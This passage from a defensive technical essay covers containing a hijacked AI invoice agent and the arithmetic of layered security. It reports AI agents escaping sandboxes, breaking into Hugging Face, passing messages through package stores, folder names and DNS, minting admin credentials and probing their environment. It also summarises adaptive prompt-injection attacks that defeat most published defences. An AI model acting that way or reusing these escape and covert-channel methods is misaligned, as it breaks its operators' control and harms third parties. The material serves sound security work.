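Most alerts are false when attacks are rare, so sharing every alert would let one system's false alarms cause stoppages in all the others. CAEP also lets the sender define "low", "medium" and "high", so a bank can't assume that "high" from two customers reflects the same evidence. The company could send "medium" automatically and reserve "high" for cases that staff have reviewed or for clear violations, such as an attempt to pay an account the agent has just changed.

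Repeated notices can also make weak evidence look strong. If the mailbox provider, the login provider and the database each send a warning because of the same suspicious email, the bank has only one piece of evidence. The `txn` field in the sample notice helps because a sender can use the same value for every notice with the same cause, but organisations would have to agree to preserve that value when they pass a warning on.

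### Central or local decisions

Central control makes it easier to keep systems consistent. One service can apply the same rules everywhere, detect combinations of actions that separate systems would miss, and revoke an agent in one place. Pang and colleagues add that engineers need to solve the hard problems of timing and scale only once.

A failure or mistake in a shared permissions service affects every connected system. Google reduced the risk of outages in Zanzibar, its permissions service, by copying the data to more than 30 locations and limiting how much capacity any one application could use. Copies don't protect against a bad rule or an intruder who controls the service, since either would affect every location.

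A central service also raises privacy concerns, because its checks could reveal which suppliers a company pays. Shared notices carry similar risks. Even an error message may reveal whether a person has an account with a service, so Tulshibagwale and colleagues advise senders to consider what their replies disclose. They also advise against identifiers that would let a recipient link information it couldn't otherwise connect. Trace data needs the same care, because a clerk's name in the `baggage` field could reach the outside firm and its subcontractors.

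Local decisions limit what each organisation learns and let it keep working when others fail. They also fit legal responsibilities better, because a bank is unlikely to let a customer's server override its own fraud checks. But a local system can miss a revocation or an earlier step, as the bank did in the fraudulent payment.

A mixture seems best for the invoice agent. The company can use one decision service for its own database and payment gateway, where it controls the rules and the records. The bank can keep its own limits and fraud checks, ask the company before each payment whether the agent's authority is still valid, and refuse the payment if either its own checks or the company's check fails. The outside firm needs only a random trace identifier and the supplier's details, while the company keeps the clerk's name in its own log.

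## Isolation and limits that hold when other checks fail

Suppose the invoice agent has obeyed the hidden line and every check so far has let the payment through. The company's loss depends on what else the agent can reach, how fast it can act, and how soon somebody can stop it. Containment means restricting the agent's reach and speed in advance, and preparing a quick way to stop it, on the assumption that it is already working for an attacker. The same limits apply to an agent that goes beyond its task without being hijacked. OpenAI rebuilt much of its containment after July 2026, when models it was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

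### Isolating the agent's code

An agent that opens attachments or runs commands should do so in a sandbox, so that a malicious file can't reach the rest of the machine. Many sandboxes are containers, which give a program its own view of the machine's files and running programs. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can expose the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an intruder who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart.

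OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes agents that used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape a container and take control of the host machine. The company now requires virtual machines for high-risk code, but these can fail too. In tests described in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, the company's strongest models attacked its defences and found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

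A virtual machine would keep a hijacked invoice agent away from other employees' files and from passwords stored on the same computer. It would not stop the fraudulent payment, because the payment travels over a connection the agent needs for its job. A virtual machine also uses more memory than a container, usually takes longer to start, and makes it harder to move files in and out.

### Restricting the network

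A firewall can limit the invoice agent to the four systems it needs, so a hijacked agent can't upload the supplier list to an attacker's website. The firewall should run outside the agent's machine, because an intruder who controls the machine can change any rules stored on it.

Data can still leave through an approved destination. The agent could paste part of the supplier list into the comments field of a request to the outside firm. OpenAI's agents took over Hugging Face machines and controlled them by exchanging commands and results through a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. A firewall that approved Hugging Face would have let this traffic through.

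The restriction also makes the agent less useful, since it can't look up a supplier's website or open a link to a delivery note. A persistent agent may try to get around it. Some of OpenAI's agents began probing their surroundings when a task required a file they had no permitted way to get. The company should therefore give its own agent an approved way to report that it can't finish a task.

### Shared services that connect isolated agents

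If several copies of the invoice agent run at once, each should have its own storage, memory and credentials. A hijacked copy can then damage only its own share of the work. But agents that look separate on a network diagram may still be connected through the services that support them.

OpenAI's agents got software from a package store called Artifactory so that they didn't need to contact public sites. The agents had no direct connection to one another, but OpenAI found that they used the store as a message board by leaving files there. They also exploited flaws in the store to make it fetch web pages for them, which gave them internet access. The store also kept old files, and agents running a different model later found a signing key there and used it to create administrator credentials.

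Agents can communicate whenever one can change something that another can observe. After OpenAI rebuilt the store and restricted its use, agents wrote messages in the names of folders. If $n$ agents can all write to and read from one service, the number of one-way channels between them is

$$n(n-1)$$

Twenty copies of the invoice agent would have 380 such channels, although the diagram would show only 20 lines to the service.

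| Service | Purpose | Hidden connection | A way to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package store | Supplies software | Agents leave files for one another or make the store fetch web pages | Let agents download only packages that staff have approved and stored in advance |
| Cache | Keeps copies of earlier results | One agent leaves a false result or a secret that another reads | Give each job its own cache and clear it afterwards |
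| Message queue | Holds jobs until an agent is free | A hijacked agent adds a job that another carries out with greater authority | Check each job against its sender's authority |
| Domain Name System (DNS) | Finds the network address for a name | An agent hides data in the name it looks up | Answer lookups only for approved names |

If the 20 copies share a cache of supplier checks, a hijacked copy could record a false supplier as verified, and the other 19 would skip the check. Separate caches prevent this, but each copy then has to repeat checks that another has already done.

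Staff can find hidden connections by listing what agents can write to each service, who can read it, and what the service will fetch or run on request. They also need to trace paths that run through several services. DNS is easy to overlook because almost every program uses it. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent in training used DNS to send questions to an outside chatbot on 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan to close indirect paths to the internet.

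### Keeping credentials where the agent cannot read them

If a hijacked agent can read a token, it can copy that token into a file or a message. A credential broker prevents this by keeping the tokens outside the sandbox. The agent sends each request without a token, and the broker checks the request's sender and destination, adds the right token, and forwards the request. If staff discover a hijack, they can cut the agent off at the broker without searching for copies of the token.

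Until then, the hijacked agent can still misuse the token through the broker. The broker should also send each token only to the service it is meant for, and remove the token from any reply. Some web services return a copy of the request they received, so an agent that got the broker to send a token to such a service could read the token in the reply. OpenAI lists "bearer reflection", apparently a trick of this kind, among its agents' methods for capturing credentials.

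Some tools work only with a password in a local settings file, so the company may have to adapt or replace them. This broker, like Dantuluri and Sundi's, is a possible source of common-cause failure.

### The invoice agent's worst loss

Sandboxes and firewalls can't limit how much money the agent sends through its permitted connection to the bank. A spending cap can. The effect of a daily cap is easiest to see in a worst case with these assumptions:

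- the company has 20 million euros in the account and no overdraft
- the hijacked agent makes two calls a second, and every call is a payment to the attacker
- each payment is for 10,000 euros, the most its token allows
- the bank carries out each payment immediately, no other check stops it, and the company recovers nothing.

The worst loss is then

$$L = \min(B,\; v\,t\,p,\; C\,d)$$

Here $B$ is the balance, $v$ is the number of payments per second, $t$ is the number of seconds until someone stops the agent, $p$ is the largest payment, $C$ is the daily cap, and $d$ is the number of calendar days the attack touches. Without a cap, the last term disappears.

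The cap has to leave room for ordinary work. If the agent makes 600 payments an hour for eight hours, at an average of 500 euros, it spends 2.4 million euros a day, so a cap of 3 million leaves some margin. The bank could add a much lower cap, such as 50,000 euros a day, for payments to accounts the company has never paid before.

| Time until someone stops the agent | No daily cap | Daily cap of 3 million euros | Additional cap of 50,000 euros for new accounts |
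|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 700,000 | 700,000 | 50,000 |
| One hour within one day | 20 million | 3 million | 50,000 |
| 17:00 to 09:00 | 20 million | 6 million | 100,000 |

The agent empties the account in under 17 minutes without a cap, but reaches the 3 million cap in two and a half minutes. Because the cap resets at midnight, the overnight loss is twice as large, assuming ordinary payments hadn't used some of the first day's allowance. A cap over any 24-hour period would keep the overnight loss to 3 million.

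The lower cap helps so much because a busy company pays many invoices but few new accounts. An attacker might get around it by arranging a small payment first, so the bank should treat an account as new for several weeks after the company first pays it.

The bank also has to add up payments from all copies of the agent and all its tokens, or each new token would come with a fresh allowance. The bank should reserve the money before making each payment, because two simultaneous requests might otherwise both use the last of the allowance.

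Caps can delay legitimate work. At the end of the month, 800 payments an hour would bring the day's total to 3.2 million euros, and the cap would leave about 400 invoices unpaid until the next day or until a manager raised it. An attacker could also use up the allowance to stop suppliers from being paid.

A rate cap gives staff more time to respond. If the bank accepts no more than 1,000 payments an hour, evenly spaced, the hijacked agent needs 18 minutes to reach the 3 million euro cap. The hourly limit is still high enough for the busiest days.

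Volume caps, which limit how much data an agent can read or send, are less useful for this agent. Suppose the company has 6,000 suppliers and the agent normally reads 4,800 supplier records a day. A hijacked agent without a cap could copy all the records in 50 minutes. A cap of 5,000 records a day would only extend this to two days, and even one leaked record might be harmful.

### Halting a running agent

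Staff can stop an agent by ending its process, but they have to find every copy. OpenAI reported shutting down all jobs that used the affected family of research models by 23 July, then found and stopped another version on 29 July.

Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November, stops a job by cutting off its access to the model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the process:

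1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of a job that needs to stop.
2. When the job next requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

A job can be halted even if the researcher who wrote it included no way to stop it. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software caches recent permission decisions, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Control Room fails closed, so if it breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, jobs can't get model output until it is working again.

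OpenAI's *Control Room* measures its 35 seconds from the decision to intervene, but most of the delay may come before that decision. In August, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a problem. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the job. At its usual speed, the invoice agent could make 70 more calls in 35 seconds and about 7,270 over the whole process.

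The September case took longer. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

Blocking a model's output prevents an agent from choosing new actions, but doesn't stop programs it has already started. On the Hugging Face machines, OpenAI's agents had installed a script that checked for new commands every five seconds. Staff therefore also need to stop such programs and cut their network connections. A company that rents its model could build a similar way to block output by sending all the agent's model requests through its own gateway.

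### Recovering afterwards

After stopping the agent, staff should preserve evidence before they clean up. Deleting a virtual machine destroys whatever was in its memory, so it is better to disconnect the machine, pause it, and copy its memory and disk to storage the agent can't reach. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials in the files OpenAI had preserved and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. This helped the two companies work out that they were investigating the same break-in.

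Next, staff replace every credential that the agent could have read or created. Anyone who has a signing key can still make new tokens after staff delete the old accounts, so the company has to replace the key and make every system reject tokens signed with the old one. This also cancels legitimate tokens, so other programs may stop working until they get new ones.

If an intruder may have altered a machine, responders need to do more than remove the intruder's accounts. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers that models had created, disabled 311 areas of the package store, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also reinstalled the software on machines they knew were compromised and began rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage. A company should check that a backup predates the intrusion before restoring it.

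Staff can reverse some of the agent's actions. They can restore the supplier's old account number if the database keeps earlier versions of each record. Restoring the whole database would also work, but it would erase legitimate changes made since the attack. The bank can try to recall a payment, but this may fail if the attacker has already moved the money. Nobody can reliably take back a leaked supplier list. Holding payments to new accounts for 24 hours would give staff time to cancel fraudulent ones, but some honest suppliers would wait an extra day for their money.

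### What OpenAI promised and what it reported doing

Section IX of OpenAI's August report lists its security measures under headings that say "Changes made", but many of them were unfinished. OpenAI described virtual machines for high-risk code as a requirement already in force, while it was still "developing" a way to halt evaluations across the company. Its later publications report more progress:

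| Measure | August 2026 | September to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating high-risk code | Reported done: virtual machines required, with two separate layers of network isolation | Reported done: sandboxes, virtual machines, and a network and cloud boundary around research jobs |
| Removing internet access | High-risk jobs barred from the internet, while restrictions on other jobs were still being introduced | Reported done for frontier training |
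| Closing paths through shared services | Package store removed from the affected environment, with work on other services continuing | DNS gap discovered in September, then blocked at two independent layers |
| Testing the boundaries with AI models | Initial tests under way, continuous testing planned | Reported in continuous use |
| Halting jobs centrally | In development | Reported in use for all frontier research jobs, and being extended to others |
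| Stopping jobs when nobody answers an alert | In development | Included in September guidelines that OpenAI was still putting into practice |

Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported the end of internet access in October. The guidelines in the last row come from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which presents full safety cases (structured arguments backed by evidence) as a long-term aim. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reported that the guidelines also call for tamper-proof records of agents' actions, which would make investigations easier.

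OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company combines these controls. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. When employees then use models outside the sandbox, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code, OpenAI depends more on the model's behaviour, automated filters and monitoring. Not all the measures in the table therefore apply to a model that a customer uses in an invoice agent.

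The evidence that these measures are in place comes from OpenAI, and the news reports largely repeat its account. The company has been fairly open about failures, including the September leak and its models' escapes from hardened virtual machines. But a 35-second halt time is weak evidence of how quickly staff would recognise a new kind of attack.

The work has also been expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and "great cost and delays" to research. On 18 August, many jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments. After the September leak, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. A company that relies on an agent to pay suppliers would need enough staff to process urgent invoices by hand during a similar stoppage.

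## How much protection several layers give together

Six layers now separate the altered invoice from the company's money, but the identity check and the token's limit miss this attack every time. The number of layers is therefore a poor measure of protection, which depends on how often the other four miss the attack and whether they tend to miss it together.

### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose three layers can each catch a false account number: the enforcement point in front of the bank, a judge model, and a clerk who approves payments to changed accounts. Each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

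$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%.

Now suppose that in 5% of attacks, the attacker has already got the false account number into the supplier's record, which all three layers consult. This common cause defeats them all at once. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so it must miss a share $q$ of the other 95%:

$$0.05 + 0.95\,q = 0.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.053$$

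The share that gets past all three is then

$$0.05 + 0.95\,q^3 \approx 0.0501$$

or about 5%, which is 50 times as many attacks as before. The table shows what happens to 1,000 attacks as the company adds layers:

| Layers | Successful attacks if failures are independent | Successful attacks with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 10 | 53 |
| Three | 1 | 50 |
| Four | 0.1 | 50 |

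With the common cause, the third layer stops only about three more attacks and the fourth stops almost none. If the company instead protected the supplier's record well enough to halve the common cause, three layers would let through about 25 attacks.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a more general formula, developed for software that AI models write, review and test. It also works for two layers of defence. If $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ are the probabilities that each layer misses attack $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all attacks, then

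$$P(\text{both miss}) = \mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[b] + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for one layer to catch tend to be hard for the other. In the example, 1% of attacks would get past both layers if they were independent, and the covariance adds about 4.3 percentage points. Ghanem also proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the layers were independent. This ratio is 5.3 in the example and would be 1 for independent layers.

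Engineers learned long before language models that using separate teams doesn't guarantee independent failures. Ghanem describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on hard cases.

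### Repeated attacks and blocked payments

An attacker who fails once can send another invoice. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{100} \approx 0.095$$

or 9.5%. After 1,000 attempts it is 63%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks. Attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. The formula would predict about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Some cases were probably much harder to attack than others, so further attempts on those added little. However, an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

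Each layer also blocks some legitimate payments. If three layers each wrongly block 2% and their errors are independent, together they block

$$1 - 0.98^3 \approx 0.059$$

or 5.9%. The invoice agent makes 4,800 payments in an eight-hour day, so staff would have about 282 blocked payments to sort out. If all three layers made their errors on the same payments, there would be only 96. Shared errors are therefore convenient for the accounts department, even though they are bad for security.

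The company could choose to block a payment only when at least two of the three layers flag it. If the layers' errors are independent, this would wrongly block about six payments a day, but it would miss 2.8% of attacks instead of 0.1%. That might be acceptable for small payments to accounts the company has paid for years. For a new account, one flag should be enough to block the payment.

### What the layers share

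Many common causes come from decisions that save money or effort, such as using one login system for everything:

| What the layers share | How it can defeat several of them | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The same model as agent and judge | Text that misleads the agent also misleads the judge | Use ordinary code wherever a fixed rule will do, and keep the invoice's free text from the judge |
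| One identity provider | An intruder who controls it can issue valid logins for the agent, the approving clerk and the security staff | Have the bank enforce its own limits, which a company login alone cannot change |
| One administrator account | Whoever holds it can edit the payment policy, silence the monitor and raise the spending cap | Use separate accounts, and require two people for risky changes |
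| One policy author | The same wrong assumption ends up in the payment rules and the monitor's rules | Have a second person write the monitor's rules from the company's payment procedure, without copying the first policy |
| The same misleading text | The agent, the judge and the clerk all read that the supplier has changed banks | Make at least one check use only the account on file |

Buying the judge from another company helps less than it might seem. Ghanem points out that different vendors often train their models on much of the same public data. The agent and the judge may also run in the same software and share prompts and sources of information.

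Several recent studies measured how often different models make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The average correlation between the errors of any two models was 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that reduce the influence of extreme cases. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families, so a company that chooses a judge from another family might gain less independence than it expects.

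Legal questions gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the other models often outvoted it.

A security system could block a payment whenever any of the 15 models flags it, so one correct model would be enough to stop an attack. But this would also combine the false alarms of all the models, and false alerts already far outnumber real ones when attacks are rare.

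Disagreement between models can still be a useful warning. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that when every model is wrong in a different way, the disagreement reveals the failure, but nobody notices if they all give the same wrong answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) likewise warns that checks based on agreement fail when models share errors.

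None of these studies involved an attacker. Someone who searches for text that fools both models may find more shared errors than ordinary questions reveal.

### Making layers fail on different attacks

Two layers can stop more attacks together than independent layers would if each is strong where the other is weak. Suppose half of all attacks change the account number and the other half inflate the amount. One check compares the account with the supplier's record and catches all of the first kind but none of the second. Another compares the amount with the order and catches all of the second kind but none of the first. Each check misses 50% of attacks. If their misses were independent, 25% of attacks would get past both, but these two together miss none. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately choosing different methods can have this effect.

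The company can make its layers differ in the information they use, the method they apply and the people who control them. For the invoice agent, the enforcement point could use ordinary code and the supplier's record, the judge could use the agent's task and its sequence of calls, and the clerk could phone the supplier on a number from the original contract. An attacker would have to get past each one in a different way. This costs more to maintain and still leaves gaps. For example, a second copy of a genuine invoice has the right account and amount, so the company also needs a check for duplicates.

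### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Alignment techniques, which aim to make a model behave as its developers intend, are another possible set of layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether seven of these techniques share seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. To show why this matters, they consider ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one case in ten billion if the failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

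Three of the techniques are relatively cheap to use with current models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and a variant uses ratings from another AI. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. According to Dung and Mai, all three share five of the seven failure modes:

- AI capabilities advance very far or in sudden jumps
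- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned
- narrow training on one bad behaviour causes misbehaviour in unrelated areas
- judging an answer is about as hard as producing it
- a model applies what it learned in training to new situations in dangerous ways.

The second and third techniques are also vulnerable to collusion between AI systems.

Dung and Mai found debate and representation engineering to be a more promising combination. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Each technique covers most of the other's weaknesses, and only dangerous generalisation clearly affects both. But Dung and Mai know of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general system, so the combination is still a research proposal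 that companies can't yet use as a defence.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on their own judgement and doesn't measure any correlations. Their table and text are also inconsistent in places. For iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, they rule out deception and collusion as failure modes in the table but write in the text that these may occur. They also leave out monitoring and other controls on a finished system, which make up most of the invoice agent's protection.

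The advice to favour techniques with different weaknesses is still sound, even when those techniques are less reliable. If the company's first layer misses 10% of attacks, a second layer that misses the same attacks adds nothing, while an independent one that misses 30% reduces the share that gets past both to 3%. If the agent and the judge had the same kind of alignment training, the company shouldn't count that training as two independent layers.

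### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The 10% miss rate in these examples is an average over some set of attacks. Real attackers choose their own attacks, and an adaptive attacker changes the attack after learning how the defence responds. A miss rate measured on a fixed list of attacks may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a layer will work in use.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks, and tested them on other office tasks. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, Slack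 and banking environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

CAISI also repeated each attack 25 times on five malicious tasks, because a model can respond differently to the same text. With these repeated attempts, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files for ransom. Their success rates varied widely, so an average can hide a high success rate on a very damaging task.

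These results concern a model from 2024. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that the problem was much broader. The researchers tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to get forbidden content from a model. The defences relied on special prompts, training on known attacks, filters that classify text, or tests meant to be hidden from the attacker. For each defence, the researchers chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

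Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues got past most of them more than 90% of the time:

| Defence | Approach | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the text so the model can tell trusted from untrusted | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
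| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96%, compared with 2% for fixed attacks |
| PromptGuard | Filters text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues also report that combining several filters didn't solve the problem. Filters of the same kind share weaknesses, so their miss rates can't simply be multiplied. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

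None of the 12 defences was an enforcement point that uses ordinary code to check details such as an account number. Narisetty and colleagues tested an enforcement point of this kind, Progent, with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time on average without Progent and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack aimed at the model that writes Progent's rules succeeded 2.6% of the time. With Progent, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

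This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same approach. They wrote only one adaptive attack, and they acknowledge that the low figure may partly reflect a poor attack. They also didn't test attacks that use only permitted actions, such as the altered invoice. Their explanation for the result is still plausible: an attacker who has fooled the model still has to find a harmful action that the rules allow.

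Public competitions have since tested many more models. In one, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. But when the organisers built a benchmark from the results, its attacks had a success rate near 100% against every agent they tested. The average over all attempts can be very misleading because an attacker needs only the best attacks.

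CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a later contest with 13 leading models, more than 400 participants and over 250,000 attempts. Participants hijacked every model at least once, although some models resisted far better than others. Some families of attacks worked on several models. Attacks that succeeded against the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. If a company uses a cheaper, weaker model to judge its agent, an attack that fools the agent may therefore fool the judge as well.

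By autumn 2026, the best models resisted nearly all the attacks from such contests. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested whether this meant the problem was solved. They attacked with a group of 16 AI agents that shared their results and could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the target took a specific action unrelated to its task, usually a harmless one. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model, so the test measured only the models' own resistance.

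Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model, resisted in 87% of scenarios through 150 attempts and in 66% with the full budget. With the full budget, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10% and three open-weight models each resisted in 1%. When the attacking agents used weaker Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all or nearly all scenarios through 150 attempts, so a company that tested it only with those attackers might have concluded that it was secure.

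If the attempts had been independent, the result after 150 attempts would imply a success rate of about 0.09% per attempt, close to the 0.1% in the earlier example. At that rate, the attacking agents should have succeeded in about 26% of scenarios by the end, but they succeeded in 34%. This suggests that they learned as they went, though with 100 scenarios some of the difference could be chance.

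Kurakin and colleagues recommend combining more robust models with other defences, but their main experiment doesn't show how much those defences would help. In a smaller test, a weaker attacker targeted the older Gemini 3.6 Flash with its outside defences switched on and still succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. They didn't repeat this test with the defences off, so we can't directly compare the two.

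### Attacks that no layer covers

A company can also have several good layers that all miss the same kind of attack because none of them looks for it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, searched for such gaps in 116 papers published up to April 2026. The survey divides an agent system into seven layers: the foundation model, reasoning, memory, tool use, coordination between agents, the wider ecosystem of software and tool providers, and governance. It also sorts attacks by how long they take to cause harm. This gives 28 combinations, and Chu found no published defence for seven of them:

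| When the harm occurs | An example for the invoice agent | Layers with no defence in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Within one model call | A hidden line changes the next payment | None |
| Later in the same session | A line in the first invoice changes how the agent handles the tenth | Foundation model |
| In a later session | The agent saves a false note about a supplier and relies on it next week | Foundation model, ecosystem |
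| After a trigger, or through gradual drift | A model with a hidden backdoor behaves normally until a certain phrase appears | Foundation model, tool use, coordination between agents, ecosystem |

Chu lists documented attacks for three of the seven gaps: slow or dormant attacks on tool use, slow or dormant attacks on coordination, and attacks through the ecosystem that cause harm in a later session. The number should probably be at least four, because the survey also describes backdoor attacks on foundation models, which it places in another of the seven gaps.

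The exact counts are uncertain for other reasons too. Chu classified all the papers alone. He also left out most unpublished industry work, so a gap in the survey doesn't prove that no company has a defence. The survey may also overstate coverage, because it counts whatever a defence's designers claim to cover, whether or not anyone has tested it. None of the ten security benchmarks that Chu reviewed tests harm that carries over between sessions, lies dormant or builds up gradually. Even so, the broad finding that researchers have concentrated on fast attacks seems reliable.

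Chu also proves that a defence which examines only one layer cannot detect an attack that leaves no trace in that layer. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it matters when multiplying miss rates, because a filter on incoming email misses every attack that arrives through a compromised software update. Before counting its layers, the company should list the attacks it is worried about and note which layers could stop each one.

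### When another layer makes things worse

Some engineers would object to adding more layers because each one is more software to maintain, with its own bugs, credentials and administrators. Saltzer and Schroeder's principles include economy of mechanism, which means keeping a design as simple and small as possible. OpenAI used a package store to keep its agents off the internet, but the store became a way for them to reach it.

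*SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment protocol in which an evaluator agent decides whether a seller has delivered what was promised before the system releases the buyer's money. This protects the buyer from a dishonest seller, but an attacker who compromises the evaluator can have the money released even if the seller has delivered nothing. Mao and colleagues describe 12 kinds of attack in which a failure in one part of a system bypasses the defences of another part and causes harm there, though they consider some speculative.

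A simple calculation shows when a new layer is worth adding. Suppose the existing layers miss 5% of attacks and a new one would stop half of those, leaving 2.5%. If the new layer also creates a separate way in that works in a share $r$ of attacks, the total becomes

$$1 - (1 - 0.025)(1 - r)$$

The benefit disappears once $r$ reaches about 2.6%. A token broker that holds every credential could easily exceed that if the company runs it badly.

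False confidence is harder to measure. A clerk may approve a payment quickly because the software has supposedly checked it, while the software's designers assume that a clerk will catch anything unusual. Ghanem cites an experiment in which people with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were also more likely to believe their code was secure. Writing code is a different situation, but a team that has added several security products could develop the same false confidence.

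The objection is strongest for layers that hold credentials or can approve actions, and for those that largely repeat an existing check. It is much weaker for a simple limit that can only refuse actions. If the bank's daily cap for new accounts fails, the company either loses its protection or has some payments delayed, but the failure doesn't give an attacker authority to pay. A company with a limited budget should start with such limits and remove layers that add little protection in tests.

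### Testing the whole arrangement

A company can't learn how its layers work together by testing each one alone. It needs a copy of the whole system with a simulated bank, a set of ordinary invoices, and attacks that include stolen tokens and altered records as well as hidden text. Staff can then test it like this:

1. **Measure the complete system.** Record how many attacks succeed, how many ordinary invoices the agent completes, how often it asks a clerk for approval, and how much delay the layers add. Narisetty and colleagues recommend similar measurements, with an attacker who knows the company's policy.
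2. **Remove one layer at a time.** If the three layers in the earlier example were independent, removing one would raise the number of successful attacks from 1 to 10 in 1,000. With the common cause, it would rise only from 50 to 53. A small change means that the layer duplicates another, that all the layers share a weakness, or that the tests contain no attacks this layer is meant to stop.
3. **Compare misses on the same attacks.** In normal operation, the judge never receives a payment that the enforcement point has blocked. In the test, every layer should assess every attack, so that staff can count joint misses and calculate Ghanem's ratio.
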